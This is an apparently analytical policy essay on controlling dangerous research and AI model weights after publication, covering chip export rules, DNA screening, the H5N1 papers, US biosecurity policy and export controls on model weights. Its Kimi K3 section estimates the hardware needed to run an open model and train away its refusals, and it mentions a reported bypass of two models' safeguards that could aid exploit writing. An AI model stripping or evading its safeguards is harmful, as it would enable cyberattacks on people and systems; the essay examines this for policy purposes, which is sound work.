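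China could stop letting its developers publish open-weight models freely. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July 2026 speech and, in his next point, called for "security and controllability". Webster thinks the Chinese government has not decided how to balance the two. If it restricted its own developers, American restrictions would achieve much more, so the US should be willing to revise any policy of free publication that assumes Chinese developers will publish anyway.

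Finally, review falls mostly on people whose work is harmless. Suppose a field produces 20,000 papers a year, ten of them dangerous, and each review costs $2,000. Reviewing them all costs $40 million, or $4 million per dangerous paper, which is cheap if even one of the ten could start an epidemic. False alarms are again the bigger problem. If reviewers wrongly block 1 percent of the harmless papers, they suppress about 200 a year, at least 20 for every dangerous one they stop. Researchers may also avoid the field. This argument is much weaker when review covers only a small class of work in which danger is common.

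### What classification misses

Directive 189 assumed that the government paid for most of the research it might want to keep secret. Businesses funded about half of US research and development in 1985 and fund roughly three-quarters now. The government generally cannot classify privately funded work outside the nuclear field, so a policy of classifying dangerous research and leaving the rest free in practice leaves nearly all of this work free. A company can finance, train and publish an AI model without any agency having the chance to decide whether it should be secret.

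The other difficulty is the risk of a rare catastrophe. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall a released model. A thousand useful releases may therefore not make up for one that helps somebody start a pandemic. Corson's panel could accept some risk because a hostile government that read an American paper still had to build factories and train engineers. If a reader can do great harm with a laptop and the published file, there is no later step left to control.

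So the policy is sound only where a reader still needs something that a government can withhold. Khawam (2026) argues the same about AI in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writing that export controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints".

### Computing power

Someone who has downloaded a large model needs advanced chips to run it quickly, and far more of them to train a better one. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022, but renting them was legal. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company that couldn't import the chips could therefore rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre.

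The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips.

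The new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

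Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several provisions against evasion. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't divide a large customer among several buildings. A later change of use can require a licence even if the chips arrived lawfully, and chips remain controlled when put into a foreign-made server. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered companies.

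The same rule removed ECCN 4E091, the classification for closed weights, which BIS had never enforced. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, stresses that BIS has not fully abandoned its older view of the cloud. Whether the rule applies depends on the chips and what their supplier knows about their use, so it does not apply to a data centre without covered chips.

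Computing controls weaken in several ways. A customer can hide its ownership behind a front company, since the licence requirement depends on what the seller knows. Developers also learn to do the same work with fewer chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds enforcement gaps and a growing grey market, and concludes that people will get round "any single point of control". Schiffer (2026), in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Even if that is true, controls can still keep a small criminal group from running a model at scale.

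### Hosting and services

Most people who want to use a large open model will pay a company to run it for them. That company can check who its customers are, watch for attacks and close accounts. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks policymakers overrate chip controls and should pay more attention to cloud services, identity checks and monitoring.

BIS's legal authority here is uncertain. For years BIS held that letting foreigners use software on a US server was not an export, as long as they could not download it. The June order to Anthropic seems hard to reconcile with that position. The order also proved clumsy, because Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time and switched the models off for everybody. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that BIS had exceeded its statutory powers. If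 BIS has this power, the firm expects it could reach many other cloud services.

Publishing a model's weights does not publish everything the model can write. Just Security argues that a model's output, such as guidance code for a missile, can itself be technical data under the ITAR or controlled technology under the EAR. A US host that supplies such output to a foreign user might be exporting it. But inspecting every answer would take away the privacy the host's customers pay for, and a customer the host rejects can go to a host abroad or run the weights privately.

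### Help for a weapons programme

A government with a published design may still need someone to explain why the version it built doesn't work. US law can restrict that help even when every fact in it is public. In 2019 Virgil Griffith, an American who worked on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, spoke at a conference in North Korea after the State Department refused him permission to travel. He argued that the talk contained only public information. He later pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate US sanctions, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to more than five years in prison.

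BIS has its own controls on US persons' support for weapons programmes, and it has applied them to AI. In May 2025 it warned that providing computing power to train an AI model could need a licence if the provider knew the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in an embargoed country.

This control has a fairly strong constitutional basis, because the helper has chosen a particular recipient, as Edler's firm had. It does little to stop a reader who needs no help, and it does not bind a foreign expert whom the United States cannot reach. As AI models become better at explaining technical failures, a weapons programme may need fewer human advisers.

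### Materials and equipment

Nuclear weapons are the oldest example of controlling what a reader needs to use published information. In 1960 the engineer Gernot Zippe described a working gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, in an unclassified report for the University of Virginia. The US government moved to classify such research the same year, too late to recall the report. But a reader still needs uranium, special steel or aluminium, and electronics to spin the rotors at a precise speed, and members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group license exports of these.

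Suppliers can weaken such controls by moving production. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan used a Malaysian factory to make centrifuge parts, and in 2003 officials stopped a ship carrying thousands of them to Libya. The controls had not kept Libya from ordering the parts, but investigators could intercept them because they had to be shipped, which would not have been possible with a file sent over the internet.

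### DNA synthesis orders

Anyone can read the published genomes of many dangerous viruses, but a person who wants to build one also needs the DNA and the skill to use it. Most laboratories order their DNA from a synthesis company. A careful company compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences, checks the customer, and refuses or investigates suspicious requests.

Screening works only if nearly every supplier does it well. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at MIT sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The researchers did not obtain a working virus. In the United States, screening began as a voluntary industry practice. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it.

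Buyers can also order a genome in short pieces or make the DNA on a machine in their own laboratory. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening software missed them. Updated software then caught most of the redesigned sequences. An advantage of controlling orders is that a company can improve its screening long after a genome has been published.

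### Running Kimi K3

Kimi K3 illustrates how control after publication depends on which step a government wants to stop. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). A hacking firm in Moscow might download it and want to use it without the safeguards.

Storing each weight in four bits, a common form of compression, reduces the file to about 1,400 gigabytes. The file fits on a cheap disk, but a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can load only 2 percent of it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 chips could hold the weights, and three servers with eight chips each would leave enough memory to run the model.

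| Step | Hardware needed | Effect of US chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Download the weights | A disk | None |
| Run one copy | About 24 H100s | Buying them needs a licence; renting them abroad stays far below the new threshold |
| Train away the refusals | With economical methods, not much more | Much the same |
| Run more than about 30 copies | More than 760 H100s | Supplying the data centre needs a licence, if the supplier knows |
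| Train a better model from scratch | Probably tens of thousands of advanced chips | Strongest effect |
| Attack a network with the results | Ordinary computers | None |

The 24 chips score about 380,000 on BIS's measure, 3 percent of the threshold. At an illustrative $3 an hour per chip, the firm would pay about $1,700 a day. One copy can serve many requests at once. Sanctions might stop an American host from renting to the firm, but a Chinese host has no such reason to refuse. So the November rule restricts large-scale use and the training of successors much more than a single copy.

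The firm might manage without any advanced chips. Moonshot's earlier model K2 used only about 3 percent of its weights for each token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word. If K3 uses the same share, the computer must read about 45 gigabytes from memory for each token. An ordinary server with enough memory, reading 450 gigabytes a second, could produce at most ten tokens a second. That is too slow for hundreds of simultaneous attacks but tolerable for one patient user.

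Smaller models will then reduce the need for any of this. Researchers at Tsinghua University estimate that the number of parameters needed for a given test score halves about every three and a half months. At that rate, a model as capable as K3 would fit on a 32-gigabyte gaming card after five to six halvings, or about 19 months, in early 2028. The estimate may be optimistic, because small models often do better on tests than in real work. But Epoch AI estimated an even shorter lag in 2025, when the best models that ran on a single gaming card were only six to twelve months behind the frontier.

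BIS could try to keep up by lowering the threshold. To catch one copy of K3 today, BIS would have to lower it from 760 chips to about 24, and the rule would then cover many ordinary business customers. Each new generation of smaller models would require another reduction, until the rule applied to gaming computers.

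## Reviewing dangerous biology before it is published

DNA suppliers can refuse a suspicious order years after a genome is published, but they miss some orders, and a reader with a well-equipped laboratory may not need them. Governments have therefore also tried to catch the most dangerous results in biology before publication. The best-documented attempt began in 2011 with two papers on bird flu. A US advisory board asked the authors to leave out key details and then reversed itself, while the Dutch government required one author to get an export licence.

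### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that by 2011 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it. Nearly all of them had been in close contact with infected birds, and nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread easily between mammals. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a less virulent strain. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

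Ehrlich (2014) reports in *H5N1* that the White House's national security staff saw the manuscripts and passed their concerns to the health department, which asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. In December 2011 the board, which had only advisory power, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the "methodological and other details that could enable replication of the experiments". *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan to still give the full papers to certain authorised researchers. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

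The plan required somebody to hold the full papers, decide who had a legitimate need for them and keep recipients from passing them on. No organisation was set up to do this. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together a group of experts that included both authors. According to Charatsis in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, the group thought redaction was not viable and urged full publication. The group liked the idea of selective access but expected that it would need much more time and international consultation.

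The details were difficult to restrict, partly because so many laboratories had a good claim to them. Public health laboratories wherever H5N1 circulated might have used them to recognise dangerous changes in local samples. Details shared with all of these laboratories would probably not have stayed secret for long. If the United States had shared them with only a few, it would have looked as if it was keeping health information from the countries whose cooperation it needed.

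### The board's reversal

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's revised paper after some scientific clarifications.

The board had more information than in December. The authors had revised their papers and explained their data, though Charatsis suspects that the revisions mostly changed wording and emphasis. Members had also received a classified briefing and unpublished information about how the virus was evolving in the wild. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term. It also thought the findings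 could improve surveillance and the choice of vaccines to stockpile.

The minority thought Fouchier's viruses seemed as dangerous as the original strain and that his paper was "immediately and directly enabling". It also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones and existing surveillance was too slow to detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

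The split suggests that p, the chance that a paper is dangerous, is hard to estimate. Eighteen people with the full manuscripts, the authors in the room and a secret briefing could not agree on how dangerous the viruses were, even though the experiments could have measured this. Withholding the papers might have achieved little by then, because two laboratories had the result, one had announced it at a conference, and the journals' reviewers had seen the manuscripts.

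The health secretary accepted the recommendations in April, and both papers were out by late June. The majority still urged the government to create a secure way of sharing sensitive results, because it expected findings "in the very near future" that only some researchers should see. Ehrlich blamed the disorder mainly on how late the risk was noticed, and said the funder should have caught it when the experiments were being designed. She proposed a presidential commission with its own staff and budget, in which the agency that funded the research would have only a limited say. Secrecy had also hurt the board, because its members could not correct leaks and false reports without breaking their promise of confidentiality.

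### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also wanted to decide whether Fouchier could publish, but it had no law specifically for this. In Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a letter to the lower house of parliament, ministers acknowledged that they had no policy or detailed rules for dual-use research at any stage, from grant application to publication. However, the EU's dual-use regulation covered H5N1 and related technology, and ministers interpreted sending the manuscript to *Science* in the United States as an export.

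CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported in April 2012 that Fouchier at first intended to publish without an export licence. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest on 24 April, the day after ministers held an international meeting of experts on the paper. The government granted the licence unconditionally three days later.

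Fouchier's employer went to court to establish that he had never needed an export licence. It relied on the regulation's exemptions for basic scientific research and for information in the public domain. Fouchier argued that he was studying the general principles of how flu viruses become airborne, and that earlier papers had already described his methods and the relevant mutations. The government replied that his individual experiments had practical aims, and that known methods can lead to new results.

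In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government on both points. It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's main purpose is to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It considered showing how a virus can become transmissible between mammals to be a practical goal. The court accepted that licensing could delay science but gave priority to preventing proliferation. It dismissed as hypothetical the complaint that no other EU country would have demanded a licence.

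The ruling on the public domain seems right, since nobody could have looked up Fouchier's results before he obtained them. The ruling on basic research is harder to defend. Almost every experiment tries to make something specific happen, so if the aim of each step counts as a practical aim, very little laboratory work would count as basic research. Fouchier did not help his case by describing the work both as basic research and as useful for surveillance and vaccines.

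The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled this judgment in July 2015, holding that the Haarlem court should not have heard the dispute. Fouchier had received an unconditional licence, so winning could not have improved his position, and the appeal court would not rule merely to guide future cases. It therefore did not say whether the judgment was correct.

The Dutch government treated the outcome as a vindication. Koos van der Bruggen, a researcher who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, told Arms Control Law that scientists and their lawyers also assumed they still needed licences. But no binding decision says so. An author who applies and succeeds has nothing to appeal, so the question can reach a court only if the government refuses a licence or an author sues before applying. (Publishing without one and waiting for a prosecutor would presumably also work.)

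It is also unclear how licensing applies in practice. A paper in a Dutch journal might need no licence because the journal is inside the EU, but readers everywhere can download it within minutes. Fouchier had already described his first results to an audience from many countries in Malta, which is also in the EU. Charatsis asks whether the exporter is the author or the editor who forwards the manuscript, and notes that sending it to reviewers in several non-EU countries might require several licences. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists publish about 100 papers a year on pathogens covered by the regulation.

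The Dutch academy had recommended a permanent committee that scientists could consult at any point in a project. The government turned this down in October 2014 because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office was independent, and that the dangers of research go beyond exports.

### US oversight since 2012

The US government concluded that it should act well before anyone wrote a paper. On 29 March 2012, while the advisory board was still meeting, the White House issued a policy on "dual-use research of concern", research whose results others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The policy required federal agencies to check the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of experiment. If nothing else reduced the risk enough, an agency could withdraw its funding, have the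 work classified or ask the authors to redact their paper.

A 2014 policy made universities and other institutions screen their own projects. That October the government stopped funding some experiments that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the halt with a special review before funding. A 2024 policy combined and widened these systems. Institutions had prepared to apply it from 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

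On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

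The United States Government's new policy (2026) bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by increasing its transmissibility or helping it resist treatment, if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The ban also covers recreating extinct pathogens and creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Unlike earlier policies, which relied on lists of agents, it applies to any agent. If it is unclear whether the ban covers a project, a single independent body reviews the project and should normally advise the funding agency within 90 days.

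The review body should have been set up by mid-October. The policy gives agencies 120 days in one passage and 180 in another to issue their own guidance, so that deadline either passed on 17 November 2026 or falls on 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until both the guidance and the review body are in place. About 40 projects were still on hold in September 2026, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. The tuberculosis projects are a surprising inclusion on a list meant for the gravest dangers, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

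SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some scientists who favour stricter regulation think the wording is too vague. The 虎嗅网 report cites the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch's worry that the policy could prove too lax as well as too strict. The drafters defined "potential" as a likelihood that relevant experts consider non-trivial, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This definition helps, but the H5N1 votes suggest that experts will disagree about what is likely.

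| Policy | Where it acts | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Funding and experiments; redaction only by request | Unlisted agents; institutions without federal money |
| 2017 | Funding | Work the health department does not fund |
| 2024 | Funding and experiments | Institutions without federal money |
| May 2025 order | Funding, by suspending it | Privately funded work |
| July 2026 | Funding and experiments; publication mainly through advice | Institutions without federal money; purely computational work |

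None of these policies requires a licence to publish. Under the 2026 policy, authors must describe their precautions in a cover letter if the journal asks, and journals "could consider" a stricter review. A risk plan attached to a grant can go further, for example by requiring researchers to alert the publisher before they submit a paper. Institutions are also supposed to avoid releasing information that compromises national security, though the policy doesn't specify who decides what does.

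Acting early helps because an experiment that nobody performs produces no results that could leak. But researchers can't always predict their results, and van der Bruggen says Fouchier's team was surprised by its own success. The 2026 policy partly deals with surprises by requiring scientists to stop work and report within 24 hours if their research turns out to meet the definition of banned research. It sets out no procedure for deciding whether they may publish what they have already found.

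The larger gap is research without federal money. A university that takes federal funds for life sciences must check all its projects in the field, including those companies pay for, and report the risky ones each year. A company that takes no federal funds is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. According to the policy, stopping all such work would take a new statute.

In 2018, a Canadian team funded by an American drug company published an account of rebuilding horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox. The project fell outside rules of this kind because horsepox was not on the US list of agents, the laboratory was abroad and the money was private. The 2026 policy would deny federal funds to a similar project, but it would not stop another company from paying for one in Canada.

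### Public papers with restricted data

Managed access is a middle option between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Scientists publish the paper, and a custodian releases the hazardous data only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Medical researchers have long shared human genetic data this way to protect patients' privacy.

In 2013 scientists in California reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence, because they knew of no antitoxin that worked against it. Other laboratories complained that they couldn't study it properly. Government scientists later found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise it, and the sequence became public. The California scientists could reverse their decision to withhold the sequence once they knew more, but they could not have reversed a decision to publish it. However, withholding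 it may also have delayed the discovery that the existing antitoxin worked.

Wittmann and colleagues (2025) built a more formal system for their paper *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led study in *Science* of how AI-redesigned toxins can evade DNA suppliers' screening software. They used openly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 toxins and other harmful proteins, then ran them through four screening programs, which could not detect them reliably. After the developers updated their software, it caught on average 97 percent of the versions judged most likely to still work.

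The researchers made none of these proteins. They estimated which ones would work by comparing predicted structures, so the 97 percent is the software's detection rate for likely threats, not confirmed ones. The remaining 3 percent also got past the updated software, which is a good reason not to publish the sequences.

Microsoft researchers found in 2023 that software for screening DNA orders could miss redesigned sequences for dangerous proteins. They warned screening companies and DNA suppliers privately, then published in October 2025 without some of the data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, controls access to the withheld material. It sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software that produced the redesigned sequences. Applicants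 state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign agreements that include confidentiality terms. IBBIS can declassify material that is no longer dangerous, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work.

This arrangement had several advantages over the H5N1 plan. The authors set it up before publication, so nobody had to create a custodian during a public controversy. The people who most needed the data were a fairly small group of screening developers and DNA suppliers, whereas the H5N1 details mattered to flu laboratories worldwide. Readers could also learn the main lesson, that the software needed updating, without seeing any dangerous sequences.

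Restricting access to the files also has weaknesses. One careless or dishonest user could release them all, and the agreement would then be useful only for suing that person. A committee may trust applicants from famous universities more readily than equally good ones from places it doesn't know. And because the team used openly available tools, a skilled outsider could probably generate similar data. Withholding the files makes misuse slower and harder, but the updated screening software is likely to prevent more harm.

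### Grading data for biological AI

The same approach can apply to the data that developers use to train biological AI models, and some already leave material out. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA that it released in 2025. As a result, the model handled such viruses poorly. But researchers have since shown that further training on virus genomes can restore part of the missing ability, and those genomes are in public databases that nobody can recall.

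In February 2026 Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Science* that governments and funders grade new biological data on five "biosecurity data levels". Most data would be at the lowest level and stay open to everyone. The upper levels would be for the small share from which an AI model could learn how genetic changes affect traits such as transmissibility in viruses that might cause a pandemic. Users of the more sensitive data would have to prove who they are and work on secure computers from which they can't copy the files.

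Limiting the scheme to new data is sensible, because little can be done about old data. Data that link a genetic change to its effect are also much harder to replace than a genome sequence, because replacing them requires experiments, often in an expensive high-containment laboratory. This makes q lower in the earlier formula, so withholding the data prevents more harm. Most of that advantage disappears if a foreign laboratory with similar equipment publishes its measurements freely.

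The main burden falls on people who design vaccines and drugs, because a model needs much the same knowledge to predict how a virus might escape immunity as to help somebody make it do so. Secure computers would let approved groups train such models, but the groups could not release the weights without releasing some of what the model had learned. A grading scheme therefore needs a rule for models as well as data. The US policy of July 2026 has no rule for either. It exempts purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. It covers a project once somebody plans to make the design in a laboratory and the project meets the policy's definitions. Otherwise, it leaves the subject to an interagency group that will monitor developments.

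### What restricted sharing does to export control status

Under the EAR, the public part of a managed-access paper counts as published and is therefore outside export control. The restricted data do not count as published, even if any qualified scientist may apply for them, because users must promise not to pass them on. Such a confidentiality agreement works much like the ban on note-taking that makes a conference closed.

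The fundamental research exclusion does not cover the restricted data either, since researchers lose it for any results they choose to withhold. A government grant can also cause them to lose it. If a risk plan under the 2026 policy requires researchers to keep some results confidential, they have accepted a restriction for security reasons and can't rely on the exclusion for those results until the restriction ends. A duty only to notify a journal should not affect the exclusion, since researchers remain free to publish.

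Not every transfer of the restricted data would need a licence. Suppose a US university holds restricted measurements on a listed virus and approves two applicants, one in Germany and one in Indonesia. If the measurements count as technology for developing or producing the virus, the university probably needs no licence to send them to Germany, which belongs to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their controls on biological items. It probably does need one to send them to Indonesia, even though it has already checked both applicants and Indonesia has had many human cases of H5N1. The university would also have to consider the nationality of an approved user inside the United States. Depositing the data with a custodian in Geneva would also be an export, though probably one that needs no licence.

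Keeping the data on a secure computer may not prevent an export, because a foreign user who can read the measurements on a screen has received the technology even if the file can't be copied. A user who can only submit a calculation and see a general result may not have received it.

A cautious American author takes on legal duties that a reckless one escapes. An author who shares the dangerous part only with vetted colleagues may need a licence for some of them, whereas posting everything online would free it all from the EAR, unless a grant or contract forbids the release. Authors in the EU don't gain the same advantage from full publication if the Haarlem court's reasoning is right, because that may need a licence too.

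BIS could fix this without changing the definition of "published" by creating a licence exception for approved repositories that verify their users, record every transfer and forbid onward sharing. The exception would have to cover scientists outside the Australia Group, at least for public health work, or it would leave out many of the laboratories that the H5N1 plan could not serve in 2012.

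## Government control over the release of model weights

The first US rule on AI model weights favoured full publication over careful sharing, as the EAR do for restricted biological data. For nearly two years the EAR contained a licence requirement for the weights of models trained with the most computing power, but a developer could avoid it by publishing the weights. The government has since tried a letter to a single company and an unpublished review framework, and members of Congress have proposed three laws. None of the measures adopted so far clearly lets officials stop a developer from posting weights.

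### The 2024 report and ECCN 4E091

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study AI models whose weights are widely available. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, reported in July 2024 that the evidence neither justified restricting such models nor ruled out restricting them later. It recommended that the government watch for growing risks and prepare to act on them.

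The Bureau of Industry and Security cited this report when it created ECCN 4E091 in January 2025. The classification covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, each roughly one step of arithmetic. About 32,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed would reach that total. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

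BIS chose training computation as its measure because it considered computation a reasonable proxy for a model's capabilities, and it said it would consider better measures as they became available. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below it were already stored around the world and also available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have been ineffective. Government experts expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities much easier. BIS also worried that a terrorist group that obtained such a model's weights even once might have permanent access to its full capabilities.

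An exporter needed a licence for every destination. BIS would normally approve applications for 18 close partners, such as Japan and Germany, and refuse the rest. However, companies based in the partner countries could often use a licence exception if they stored the weights securely. The rule also applied to foreign developers who trained closed models on chips made with US technology.

It had two main exclusions:

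1. Published weights. If weights met the general definition of "published", ECCN 4E091 did not cover them. It also left out published weights that somebody had trained further, up to a limit.
2. Closed models weaker than the best open one. A closed model was exempt if its training had used fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model.

The limit on further training was 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the number in the second exclusion, whichever was higher. Suppose the best open model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and a company privately added 1.5 × 10^25 more. The total would pass 10^26, but the company would still be within the limit.

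The Bureau of Industry and Security gave practical reasons for both exclusions. It knew of no open model above the threshold, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being, because small research groups could study safety, small companies could build products such as translation tools, and governments could examine the models for themselves. It reasoned that nobody would have a reason to steal a weaker closed model when a better model was free to download.

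These reasons depended on facts that could change, but the first exclusion had no conditions. If a developer had published the weights of the most capable model in the world, they would have become exempt from export control as easily as those of a weak model. BIS could have limited the exclusion to models no stronger than those already available, but it promised to keep monitoring the risks instead.

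### Two models with the same abilities

Suppose two US developers each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the models score the same on every test. ECCN 4E091 is in force, and no open model comes close to either. Each developer has a customer in Brazil, which is not one of the 18 partners. While both models are closed, each developer needs a licence to send its customer the weights, and BIS will probably refuse it.

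Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and each needs an export licence to send its weights to a known customer in Brazil. One developer then posts its weights for anyone to download. Its customer can now take a copy without a licence, and so can a military laboratory in a country under a US arms embargo. The other developer still needs a licence to send its model to its one customer.

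The second exclusion might not help the first developer either. Suppose officials decide that matching the posted model takes 2 × 10^26 operations. The first developer's closed model used exactly that many, and the exclusion covers only models that used fewer, so it remains controlled. A third company's closed model, which used 1.5 × 10^26, is no longer controlled, even though that company had nothing to do with the posting. A Chinese developer's posting would have had the same effect, since the definition of "published" does not depend on who publishes.

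In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security described this exclusion as covering models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the rule itself was based on the number of training operations. These tests can give different results, because developers who learn to train more efficiently can match a model's power with fewer operations. If officials decided that 1.2 × 10^26 operations were now enough to match the posted model, the third company's weaker model would remain subject to export controls. The argument about theft also applies equally to a closed model that only matches the published one, so excluding closed models no more capable than a published one would have made more sense.

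### An unenforced rule

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal it. Section 740.27, as shown in eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, still referred to ECCN 4E091 on 7 August 2026. For about eighteen months, until the November rule on data centres removed the classification, a developer sending closed weights abroad relied on an announcement that BIS could have withdrawn. Closed weights are still subject to the EAR, and BIS can require a licence for them in other ways.

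Policy had meanwhile moved further in favour of open models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration let developers choose between open and closed release. It wanted the government to encourage open models, partly because American ones might become a standard for business and research worldwide. A year later, the administration applied export controls to two closed models that customers were already using.

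### The June 2026 letters

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a single company that named exports need a licence. This letter concerned the publicly available Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The bypass could have let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

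Anthropic now needed a licence to give access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Many of them are presumably citizens or permanent residents, whom the order would not have covered. But Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

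The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to use these grounds for a requirement that covered every foreign person regardless of country.

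The firm also doubted that a model meets the legal definition of "technology", which is information required to develop, produce or use something else. The letter did not specify what else the model was required for. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to what BIS had advised the cloud industry for years. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

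The letter nearly reversed the 2025 approach. ECCN 4E091 had controlled copies of the weights and expressly excluded remote access, whereas the letter shut down remote access to models whose weights Anthropic had never offered to anyone.

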